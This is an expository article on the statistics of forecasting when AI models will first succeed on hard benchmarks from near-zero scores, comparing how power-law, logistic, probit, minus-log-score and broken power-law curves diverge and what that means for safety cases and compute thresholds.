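# Uncertainty about curve shape when extrapolating AI benchmark scores up from near zero

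## Near-zero benchmark scores and the forecast of a first success

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each answer, and a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to track the progress of AI models and to predict it. To make a prediction, they score a series of small or early models, fit a curve to the scores, and extend it to estimate the score of a larger or later model. This method needs scores that rise visibly from one model to the next. On hard benchmarks, the small models often all score at or near zero, so a forecaster who wants to know when a later model will first solve a task has almost nothing to fit. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that such scores give no trend to extrapolate.

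Developers want these forecasts because a large training run costs too much to repeat by trial and error. They test data and training methods on cheap models, then use what works best to train the expensive one. A model's loss (its average error in predicting text) is fairly easy to forecast from the cheap models, but van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a lower loss does not reliably improve the task performance that developers are paying for.

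Safety teams have a different reason to forecast a first success, which is that they want the score to stay at zero. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that rests on an "inability argument", the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A team can test for this inability in an existing model but has to forecast it for a planned one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how this could go wrong. Evaluators might watch for weaker precursor abilities, but if the gap between these and the dangerous ability is smaller than they expected, the dangerous ability could arrive before the next scheduled test.

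Company policy and European rules already call for forecasts of this kind. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to determining whether a model "has met or will meet" a critical capability level. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Its signatories undertake to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), an inability argument is conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety. The size of the margin needed depends on which curve shapes one considers plausible.

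### The floor, and what a zero can mean

The *floor* is the average score to expect from blind guessing. On free-answer tasks, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the floor is zero or very close to it. On multiple-choice tasks, it is one divided by the number of options, so a score of 25% on a four-option test is no better than 0% on a free-answer test.

Many benchmarks mix multiple-choice questions with questions that require an exact answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions, of which 24% are multiple-choice with five or more options and the rest require an exact answer. Blind guessing therefore adds at most a fifth of 24%, or 4.8 percentage points, to the expected score. Yet in the original results GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2 scored 3.0%, probably because a multiple-choice question went forward to human review only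 if leading models did worse on it than random guessing. A model that is drawn to the wrong options can score below the guessing rate. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

A *near-zero score*, then, is one so close to the floor that it rests on no successes or a handful. On free-answer tasks there is a further trap, since a measured zero need not be a true zero. Suppose a model succeeds on any attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. The chance of no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that would still produce an unbroken run of failures 5% of the time solves

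$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. This value of $p$ is a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, every attempt would fail less than one time in twenty. Medical statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and cautions that "no events" does not mean "no effect".

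If a model fails all 50 tasks of a benchmark, with one attempt at each, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/50, or 6% (5.8% by the exact formula). A model that succeeds about once in 17 attempts could still have scored zero. Lowering the bound takes many more attempts. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 straight failures put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

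All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and representative. Fifty attempts at one task bound the success rate on that task but not on the other 49 tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on an AI agent's chance of finishing a multi-step task within a budget of attempts. It warns that the bounds hold only under its stated modelling assumptions, and that changing those assumptions can substantially alter the certified budget.

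### Training compute and its logarithmic axis

The horizontal axis of the curve is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a rate rather than a total. Training compute totals can be very large. For example, the European Commission's chapter explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP.

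Compute budgets also cover a huge range. Van Adrichem and colleagues work with Delphi, an open series of language models at twelve compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP, a more than 30,000-fold range. On a linear axis, every model up to $10^{21}$ FLOP would sit in the leftmost 1% of the plot. Forecasters therefore plot the logarithm, $x = \log_{10} C$, where $C$ is compute. Each tenfold increase, or *decade*, then takes up the same width, and Delphi covers about four and a half of them. The scale also suits the way developers plan, since they enlarge training runs by multiplying. But it makes errors look small, because a miss of one decade on the plot is a tenfold error in compute.

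In Delphi, every model below $10^{22}$ FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems with free-form answers. Scores barely changed over about three and a half orders of magnitude of compute, which leaves little trend to fit a curve to. Forecasters can also plot scores against loss, measured capability or release date instead of compute, and this choice can change the forecast too.

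### First success

The *first success* is the point on the horizontal axis at which the expected number of solved tasks reaches one, where "expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same test. That point depends on how many tasks there are and how many attempts the model gets, so a forecast of it has to state both.

If a model tries each of $N$ tasks once, with a mean score of $p$, the expected number of solved tasks is $Np$, which reaches one when $p = 1/N$. That is a mean score of 2% for 50 tasks and 0.2% for 500 similar tasks. The first success therefore comes earlier on a longer benchmark, without any change in the models.

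Expecting one success is not the same as being sure of one. If the 50 tasks are independent and equally hard, the chance of solving at least one at a mean score of 2% is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

A model exactly at the point of first success would therefore still solve no tasks more than a third of the time. The 64% chance of at least one success changes if the assumptions fail. If the model always solves one particular task and never solves the other 49, the mean is still 2%, but at least one success is certain. If all 50 tasks depend on a single trick that the model finds 2% of the time, the chance of any success is just 2%. The expected number of solved tasks is one in every case, so it is a more stable quantity than the chance of seeing a success.

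Repeated attempts matter even more. Many evaluators give a model $k$ tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. If attempts are independent and tasks are equally hard, the expected number of tasks solved is $N[1-(1-p)^k]$, where $p$ is now the success rate per attempt. Setting this to one gives the following thresholds.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Success rate per attempt at first success |
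|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.40% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.067% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.20% |

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how many attempts developers' published reports allow per challenge. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, while a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. The paper also notes that a 0% score published without a denominator or rounding convention does not establish that the model had zero successes.

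### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of interval

A forecaster fitting a curve to benchmark scores first chooses a *functional form*, the type of curve, such as a straight line or an S-shape. The form has adjustable numbers called parameters, such as a line's height and slope. The forecaster then picks the parameter values that best match the scores.

*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about a curve's parameter values, assuming the curve's form is correct. It can be extreme when scores are near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a two-parameter S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the family's 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. They explain that scores so close to zero barely constrain the S-curve, because a wide range of slopes fits them.

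*Form uncertainty* is uncertainty about which functional form is right, and on which axis. It remains even when the parameters are settled. Many different two-parameter curves can pass exactly through the same two points, and past experience does not single out one of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases they examined. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple family of curves captures the full range of behaviour. More attempts with the same weak models will reduce parameter uncertainty, but will reduce form uncertainty much less if the candidate curves agree closely over the range where those models lie.

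Forecasts usually come with an interval, and it helps to ask what the interval is for. A *confidence interval* for a curve is a range for the curve itself, that is, for the average score of models at a given level of compute. A *prediction interval* is a range for the score that one new model will actually get on one actual test. It has to be wider, because it includes the luck of the test and the differences between models of the same size. (Two training runs can share a recipe and a budget and still differ through their random starting points, which is why van Adrichem and colleagues average over three runs at most budgets.)

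If a forecaster knows the curve exactly, and it is at 2% for the next model, the confidence interval for the curve has zero width. But on 50 independent, equally hard tasks with one attempt each, that model will solve none about 36% of the time, one about 37% of the time and two about 19% of the time. A 95% prediction interval for its score runs from 0% to 6%. A developer choosing between training recipes may care mostly about the curve, but a safety team about to approve a particular model needs the prediction interval. The standard calculations of both intervals assume that the functional form is correct.

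### The running example

A small example illustrates the difficulty. Two models share a training recipe, and the larger has ten times the training compute of the smaller. On a benchmark of 50 free-answer tasks, the smaller model succeeds on 0.01% of its attempts and the larger on 0.05%. If $x$ is the number of decades (factors of ten) of compute above the smaller model, the smaller is at $x = 0$ and the larger at $x = 1$. One success in 50 tasks, with one attempt each, is a mean score of 2%, forty times the larger model's rate. Forecasting the first success therefore means estimating how many decades past $x = 1$ the mean score reaches 2%.

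A single pass through the benchmark would not reveal these rates. The smaller model would score zero with a probability of 99.5% and the larger with a probability of 97.5%, so a zero barely helps to tell them apart. Somewhat bigger tests have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that seeing no events in 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely if the event rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Measuring such rates takes repeated attempts. With 200 attempts at every task, 10,000 in all, the smaller model would succeed once on average and the larger five times. Evaluators sometimes use more. Van Adrichem and colleagues drew 4,096 attempts per problem to rank seven models whose AIME accuracies ranged from 0.06% to 0.81%.

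The example treats both rates as exact, which removes measurement noise and leaves the choice of curve. It also assumes one attempt per task. With 100 attempts at each of 50 equally hard tasks, the threshold would drop to 0.02% per attempt, which lies between the two models' rates, so the forecaster would not need to extrapolate. (If all of the larger model's successes fell on a single task, 100 attempts would yield 0.92 solved tasks on average instead of 2.4, and the first success would still lie ahead.) With one attempt per task, the forecaster has to extrapolate. A straight line, a power law and an S-curve can each pass exactly through both points, but they reach 2% at very different levels of compute.

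## How different smooth curves fit the same low scores and then diverge

In the running example, every candidate curve passes exactly through both known points, 0.01% at $x = 0$ and 0.05% at $x = 1$, but the choice of curve can change the compute predicted for the first success by more than a factor of ten.

### Five formulas

In each formula below, $p$ is the mean score as a fraction, $x$ is the number of tenfold increases in compute over the smaller model, and the other letters are parameters to fit.

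- **Log-linear fit:** $p = a + bx$. Each decade adds the same number of percentage points.
- **Power-law fit:** $p = p_0 \, 10^{\beta x}$. Each decade multiplies the score by the same factor.
- **Logistic curve:** $p = A / (1 + e^{-b(x-m)})$. The score climbs in an S-shape to a ceiling $A$ and passes half of it at the midpoint $m$. If the forecaster sets $A$ to 100%, two parameters remain.
- **Probit curve:** $p = \Phi((x-m)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under a bell curve to the left of a given point. It looks much like the logistic curve but has thinner tails.
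- **Minus-log-score form:** $-\ln p = D \, 10^{-\alpha x}$. Minus the logarithm of the score falls as a power of compute.

The minus-log-score form is the least familiar, but it can be derived from how loss scales with compute. A model's loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. If this loss falls as a power law in compute, as training loss tends to, then so does minus the logarithm of the success rate. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the formula this way.

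Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, chose a Weibull curve based on the data. They first considered a power law for the score's shortfall from a limit, but such a curve only flattens as compute grows, and scores on some benchmarks, such as the school science questions of ARC-Easy, steepened before they flattened. Toxicologists have long used the Weibull curve to describe the effect of a dose. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2014), in *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints*, present it alongside the logistic and probit curves and describe them as "similar but not identical".

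As written, the four curves other than the line assume a floor of zero. For multiple-choice tasks, Krajewski and colleagues rescale the score to $(p-g)/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the guessing rate, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. This corrects the average but does not reduce the noise from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to 0.05% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It scores 25.04% on average, and the excess over 25% reaches two standard errors only after about five million attempts. On free-answer tasks, where a model with no ability never succeeds, 10,000 attempts would be enough.

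### Solving the running example

Each curve becomes a straight line under the right transformation of the score. For a power law this is the logarithm, for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and for a probit curve the inverse of $\Phi$. If $T(p)$ is the transformed score, a line through the two known points reaches 2% at

$$x = \frac{T(0.02) - T(0.0001)}{T(0.0005) - T(0.0001)}.$$

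| Curve | $T(p)$ | At 0.01% | At 0.05% | At 2% | First success (decades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | $\log_{10} p$ | −4.000 | −3.301 | −1.699 | 3.29 |
| Logistic | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | −9.210 | −7.600 | −3.892 | 3.30 |
| Probit | $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | −3.719 | −3.291 | −2.054 | 3.89 |
| Minus-log-score | $\ln(-\ln p)$ | 2.220 | 2.028 | 1.364 | 4.46 |
| Log-linear | $p$ | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 49.75 |

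Under the power law, the score grows fivefold per decade, so the 200-fold growth needed from the smaller model's 0.01% takes $\log 200 / \log 5 = 3.29$ decades.

Excluding the straight line, the answers range from 3.29 to 4.46 decades, a factor of about 15 in compute. If the larger model took $10^{22}$ FLOP to train, the power law predicts the first success at about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the minus-log-score form predicts it at about $2.9 \times 10^{25}$. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, $10^{25}$ FLOP, lies between the two.

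The spread arises because the curves differ in how fast their growth slows. The next table gives the factor by which the score would multiply over a decade if its growth rate at that moment stayed the same.

| Curve | At 0.01% | At 0.05% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Logistic | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Probit | 5.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Minus-log-score | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

All four curves have to grow exactly fivefold between the two models. The power law grows at a constant rate. The minus-log-score form starts faster and ends slower because its growth rate is proportional to $-\ln p$, which shrinks from 9.2 to 3.9 as the score climbs from 0.01% to 2%. The probit curve also slows, because its growth rate deep in the tail is roughly proportional to its distance from the midpoint. The slowdown is barely visible between the two models, but over the remaining fortyfold increase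 it adds up to more than half a decade for the probit curve and more than a full decade for the minus-log-score form.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the minus-log-score form well above this region. They fitted it only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. They also found that fits could be brittle below a compute threshold that differs from task to task. With those exclusions, the form predicted the scores of held-out models with up to 6.7 times the compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. This is good evidence for the form in the middle of the scale, but it doesn't show whether it holds at 0.05%.

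### Why low scores cannot reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve and the power law give almost the same first success, 3.30 and 3.29 decades, because far below its midpoint a logistic curve is a power law. When $x$ is much smaller than $m$, the exponential in the denominator is enormous, so the 1 beside it hardly matters:

$$p = \frac{A}{1 + e^{-b(x-m)}} \approx A e^{b(x-m)} = \left(A e^{-bm}\right) e^{bx}.$$

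This is an exponential in $x$. Since $x$ is a logarithm of compute, $e^{bx}$ is proportional to $C^{\,b/\ln 10}$, a power of compute. The relative error of the approximation is about $p/A$, which is one part in two thousand when the ceiling $A$ is 100% and the score $p$ is 0.05%.

The approximation has only two parameters, the slope $b$ and the product $Ae^{-bm}$. In the running example, the two scores fix $b$ at about 1.61 and the product at about 0.0001. They barely constrain the ceiling $A$ and the midpoint $m$ separately, because a higher ceiling and a later midpoint cancel out. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 0.43 decades to the right leaves both low scores almost unchanged. Statisticians call such parameters *non-identifiable*.

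A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100% because some questions have faulty answer keys and because models trained with a given recipe may never solve some tasks. If models can solve only five of a benchmark's 50 tasks, and those five are equally hard, the ceiling is 10%. Every logistic curve in the following table passes exactly through both points of the running example.

| Ceiling | Tasks within reach | Midpoint (decades) | First success (decades) |
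|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.72 | 3.30 |
| 50% | 25 | 5.29 | 3.32 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.28 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 2 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 2% | 1 | 3.25 | never |

Changing the ceiling hardly moves the predicted first success unless the ceiling is close to 2%. In that case only one task is within reach, so the expected number of solved tasks approaches one but never reaches it.

Biologists face the same problem when they fit growth curves to young populations of cells. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* fits a logistic model to simulated early measurements of spheroids, which are small balls of growing cells. Twenty-two measurements over the first five days gave only a lower bound on the maximum size, since the maximum has to exceed whatever size the spheroid has already reached. A benchmark forecaster likewise knows only that the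 ceiling is above 0.05%.

More attempts with weak models do not solve this problem. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider worked out where to place measurements to estimate a curve's slope, midpoint, lower limit and upper limit together, for responses on a continuous scale. For the logistic curve, the best design puts a quarter of the measurements at each extreme of the range and a quarter at each of two points on either side of the midpoint, where the curve is about 27% and 73% of the way from its lower limit to its upper limit. Models that score near zero can supply only the lowest of these four groups.

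Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, wanted to fit benchmark scores against loss using a sigmoid with a free floor and ceiling, but most of the small models they had trained scored at the level of random guessing. They added stronger models from other developers to fit the rest of the curve. The fit depends on those models following the same curve as the small ones.

A sigmoid can estimate the ceiling well once the data reach the upper bend. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and follows performance until it levels off near 65%. Fitting a sigmoid gave an estimated limit of 64.5%. Modelling the shortfall from the limit as a power law gave an estimated limit of 100% when the fit began at 1,500 GPU-hours and 74% when it began at 5,000. This supports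 using a sigmoid near the top of the curve, but it has little bearing on a series of models that are all still at the bottom.

The slope in the running example is known because both rates are exact. When near-zero scores are noisy, the slope is uncertain as well as the curve's shape, as in the Qwen2.5 forecast by van Adrichem and colleagues.

### Forecasting a 50% score instead

A developer may care more about when a model becomes useful than about when it first succeeds. If the target is a score of 50%, the same five curves give very different predictions of when a model will reach it.

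| Curve | Decades to 2% | Decades to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 3.29 | 5.29 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 3.30 | 5.72 |
| Probit | 3.89 | 8.68 |
| Minus-log-score | 4.46 | 13.47 |
| Log-linear | 49.75 | about 1,250 |

The power law and the logistic curve also diverge. The amounts of compute they predict for a score of 2% differ by about 3%, but for a score of 50% they differ by a factor of 2.7. The power law has no ceiling, so it keeps rising fivefold per decade of compute and predicts impossible scores above 100% beyond 5.72 decades, where the logistic curve is at its midpoint. The logistic forecast of 5.72 decades depends on a ceiling of 100%, and the two low scores are no evidence for that ceiling. If the ceiling were 50%, the curve would approach the 50% target but never reach it.

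The probit and minus-log-score forecasts of 8.68 and 13.47 decades are hard to believe. Thirteen decades above any realistic training run is more compute than anyone will ever have, so the minus-log-score forecast is effectively "never, with this recipe". A forecaster who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the minus-log-score curve, but that reason comes from outside the data, because the curve fits both scores perfectly.

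### The straight line near a floor

The log-linear fit's estimate that reaching 2% would take about 50 decades is wrong in a more basic way. The line rises by 0.04 percentage points per decade because that is the difference between the two models' scores. Extended to smaller models, it crosses zero a quarter of a decade below the smaller of the two and predicts negative scores below that point.

Any curve that rises from a floor must steepen at first. A line through two points on the steepening part lies below the curve to their right while the curve keeps steepening. The log-linear fit therefore gives a later first success than any curve that keeps steepening up to 2%, as the other four do. It sets a limit on how late a forecast could be if progress stopped accelerating immediately, but it is a poor estimate of when success will come.

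Adding more weak models makes the problem worse. Suppose a third model, a decade below the smaller of the first two, scores 0.002%, as the power law predicts. The best-fitting line through all three points is flatter, and its forecast moves from 50 decades to 82. The power-law forecast would not change.

The same method can work well in the middle of the scale. Between 25% and 75%, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% stays within one percentage point of a straight line. A forecaster who has had success with log-linear fits on moderately hard benchmarks could easily use them on a new, harder one, where they fail.

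### What it would cost to tell the curves apart

One obvious remedy is to train a third model halfway between the first two, at $x = 0.5$, and see which curve it falls on. Suppose the rates at the end points are known exactly. The standard error of a success rate measured over $n$ attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two predictions that differ by $\delta$ to lie two standard errors apart, the forecaster needs about

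$$n = \frac{4p}{\delta^2}$$

attempts, where $p$ is the higher of the two predictions.

| Curve | Predicted score at $x = 0.5$ | Attempts needed to separate it from the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.02236% | – |
| Logistic | 0.02236% | about 3 trillion |
| Probit | 0.02285% | about 38 million |
| Minus-log-score | 0.02324% | about 12 million |
| Log-linear | 0.03000% | about 200,000 |

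A forecaster needs about 38 million attempts, or 760,000 on each of the 50 tasks, to have a 50% chance of clearly distinguishing the probit curve from the power law. An 80% chance requires about 74 million. The largest number of attempts per task described so far, 4,096, would total about 205,000 on this benchmark, which is just about enough to reject the straight line.

These figures also assume that the third model lies exactly on its family's curve. The two predictions differ by about 2% of the success rate, and chance differences between training runs can easily be larger than that. If they are, no number of attempts with a single model would show which prediction is right.

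A third model at $x = 2$ would be far more informative, but it would need ten times the compute of the larger one. The power law predicts a score of 0.25% there and the probit curve predicts 0.21%. Telling them apart would take about 64,000 attempts, some 600 times fewer than at the halfway point.

Statisticians have known for decades that logistic and probit curves are hard to tell apart. *Choosing between logit and probit models* (2016), an overview for econometricians, describes tests for distinguishing them and concludes that the tests are only modestly effective and have little power without large samples. Even data from the middle of the curve may therefore not show clearly which one fits better.

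The curve that best fits the existing points may not predict best. Krajewski and colleagues compared the minus-log-score form with a more flexible formula that allows one change of slope. Averaged over their benchmarks, the flexible formula fitted the training runs more closely, with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points against 1.1. It did slightly worse on the larger held-out models, with an average error of 2.0 points against 1.5.

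The same ambiguity about curve shape appears on other axes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both a log-sigmoid and a log-linear law to scores during reinforcement learning and reports that both describe the observed range well. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit a sigmoid and an exponential to the trend in the length of task that AI models can complete. The sigmoid follows the existing points more closely, but they conclude that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

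### How the spread of task difficulty shapes the curve

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, and the shape of its curve depends on how difficulty varies among them. In the simplest case, each task has a compute threshold below which models always fail and above which they always succeed. The mean score at a given level of compute is then the share of tasks whose thresholds lie below that level, so the score curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. A normal distribution of thresholds gives a probit curve, a logistic distribution gives a logistic curve, and a Gumbel distribution gives the minus-log-score form.

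Choosing a curve near zero therefore means assuming something about the easiest tasks. The lower tail thins out slowest for the logistic distribution, faster for the normal and fastest for the Gumbel. When the tail is thin, scores grow rapidly deep inside it and slow markedly on the way out, which is why the three forecasts come in the order 3.30, 3.89 and 4.46.

Success rates on real tasks rise more gradually. Fifty tasks with sharp thresholds could only give scores in steps of 2%, so the rates of 0.01% and 0.05% must come from tasks that the models solve only occasionally. Suppose each task has a logistic curve with the slope of the running example, and the midpoints are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one decade. While all the tasks are still far below their midpoints, a task one decade easier than another contributes five times as many successes. With this weighting,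 half of all successes come from the easiest 5% of tasks, which is two or three tasks on a 50-task benchmark.

These few tasks also largely determine when the first success comes, since the expected number of solved tasks reaches one when the individual success rates add up to one. Two easy tasks at 50% each are enough, however hard the others are. But once a model nearly always solves the easy tasks, further growth has to come from harder ones whose success rates may have been too low to measure. The bottom rows of the ceiling table show this situation. A forecaster who looks only at the mean cannot distinguish it from a benchmark of 50 equally hard tasks.

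Records for individual tasks can distinguish these curves, often after only a few successes. The larger model would succeed about five times in 10,000 attempts. If all 50 tasks were equally hard, those five successes would fall on five different tasks about 81% of the time, and all on one task about one time in six million. Five successes on a single task would therefore show that the mean score is little guide to performance on the other 49.

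*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a related result for repeated attempts with a fixed model. On any single problem, the chance of still having no success shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole benchmark, however, minus the logarithm of the average success rate can fall much more slowly, as a power law. The paper shows that this happens if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates behaves like a power law near zero. The hardest problems determine the shape of this curve because they are still unsolved after many attempts, whereas a first success depends on the easiest problems. In both cases the average curve can have a shape that no individual curve has, so a good theory of how models learn one task would not by itself give the right formula for the benchmark.

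Averaging also weakens the argument for the minus-log-score form. If a model's loss on each task falls as a power law, the formula describes $e^{-\text{average loss}}$, which is the geometric mean of the success rates. A benchmark score is the ordinary mean, which is at least as high and can be much higher. With two tasks at success rates of 1% and 0.0001%, the geometric mean is 0.01% and the ordinary mean is 0.5%, fifty times as high. The two means agree only when the tasks are similarly difficult. Krajewski and colleagues, who fitted the form to whole benchmarks, leave open how it relates to mixtures of difficulty.

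### Guessing-rate and ceiling terms

Xu and colleagues address this problem by grouping tasks before fitting any curves. They trained nine language models with between 122 million and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and used the eight smaller ones to predict the largest one's performance. For each task, they drew 100 answers from each small model and recorded how the success rate changed with model size. They then grouped tasks whose success rates changed in similar ways, fitted a curve to each group, dropped groups whose curves did not rise reliably, and extrapolated the rest. Finally, they converted the prediction for this predictable subset into one for the full benchmark.

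Their formula extends the minus-log-score form at both ends:

$$p = g + (1-g)\, e^{-aC^{-b} - c}.$$

Here $g$ is the guessing rate, and $c$ lowers the ceiling to $g + (1-g)e^{-c}$. To see whether the extra terms help, Xu and colleagues removed them separately and together, and compared the errors on BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-pro (multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge). The table gives the absolute error in percentage points, first for the predictable subset and then for the full benchmark.

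| Formula | BBH | MATH | MMLU-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both terms | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 1.26 / 1.39 |
| Without the ceiling term | 2.15 / 4.10 | 1.50 / 1.36 | 3.85 / 3.96 |
| Without the guessing-rate term | 10.40 / 11.65 | 3.96 / 3.22 | 4.40 / 4.32 |
| Without either term | 8.90 / 8.85 | 3.33 / 2.70 | 4.30 / 4.20 |

The full formula had the smallest error in every column. Leaving out the guessing rate $g$ increased the error most, particularly on BBH, where the error on the full benchmark rose from about half a point to almost twelve. Xu and colleagues attribute this to tasks with a limited set of possible answers, on which even small models score above zero. Without $g$, the formula can only fit scores from lucky guesses as if they were early signs of ability.

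The result for MATH is harder to explain that way. Its problems have free-form answers, so the guessing rate should be close to zero, yet removing $g$ still quadrupled the error on the full benchmark. Perhaps $g$ helps there because it lets the curve stay flat before it rises. If so, the fitted value describes the starting level of a group of tasks and should not be read as a guessing rate.

The comparison is limited evidence about curve shape. It uses a single target model, and it does not test every formula on the same tasks, because the rule for dropping groups depends on the fitted curve. On BBH, the predictable subset ranged from 48% to 57% of the benchmark, depending on the formula. The target model also scored 82% on BBH, 48% on MATH and 57% on MMLU-pro. At scores that high, a ceiling term can affect the prediction, whereas the first success in the running example hardly depends on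 the ceiling unless the ceiling is close to 2%.

Xu and colleagues also had to exclude the tasks that matter most for a first success. Before grouping the tasks, they removed any that every small model had failed in all 100 attempts, reasoning that no one can estimate from such a record when success will begin. If the 50 tasks in the running example were equally hard, about 47 would have no successes after 100 attempts by each of the two models, and the method would exclude them.

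## Curves whose slope changes: broken power laws and emergence points

In the running example, the power law gave the earliest first success, at 3.29 decades. Success could come even earlier if growth speeds up. On a plot of log score against log compute, where a power law is a straight line, some measured curves bend upwards partway along.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves. It is a *broken power law*, a series of power-law segments joined smoothly, and astrophysicists already used formulas of this kind. If $y$ is the score or error and $q$ is the quantity being increased, such as compute or the number of training examples, then

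$$y = a + b\,q^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\left(\frac{q}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}.$$

- $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches as $q$ grows.
- $b$ sets the height of the first segment.
- $c_0$ is the starting slope on the log-log plot. Because of the minus sign, it is positive for an error that falls and negative for a success rate that rises.
- $n$ is the number of *breaks*, the places where the slope changes.
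- $d_i$ is the position of break $i$ on the horizontal axis.
- $c_i$ is the size of the break, meaning the amount by which the slope changes there.
- $f_i$ is its sharpness. The smaller the value, the more abrupt the change.

When $q$ is far below $d_i$, the corresponding bracket in the product is almost exactly 1, so it has little effect. When $q$ is far above $d_i$, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters and the whole factor becomes approximately $(q/d_i)^{-c_i}$, which adds $c_i$ to the exponent. This change goes from 10% to 90% complete over about $1.9 f_i$ decades of $q$. If scores start out flat at the guessing rate, $c_0$ is zero and the first rise in scores is a break.

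A curve with one break has six parameters, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so evidence for it has to come from predicting points left out of the fit rather than from a close fit.

### A break in the running example

Suppose the exponent doubles two decades of compute above the smaller model. Up to $x = 2$, the score multiplies by 5 per decade and reaches 0.25%. After that it multiplies by 25 per decade, so the remaining eightfold growth takes $\log 8/\log 25 = 0.65$ decades. The first success comes at 2.65 decades, compared with 3.29 if the exponent stays constant, so it takes 4.4 times less compute.

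More generally, if a sharp break at $d$ decades multiplies the exponent by $m$, the first success comes at $d + (3.29 - d)/m$ decades. The table gives the result for an exponent that doubles or halves.

| Position of the break (decades) | First success if the exponent doubles | First success if it halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 5.58 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

All six curves pass exactly through both known scores, but their forecasts span a factor of about 2,700 in compute, compared with about 15 for the smooth curves excluding the straight line. The right-hand column is the most worrying for a developer hoping for a useful model, while the middle column is the most worrying for a safety team because the first success comes earlier there than under any of the smooth curves.

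### Why points before a break do not reveal it

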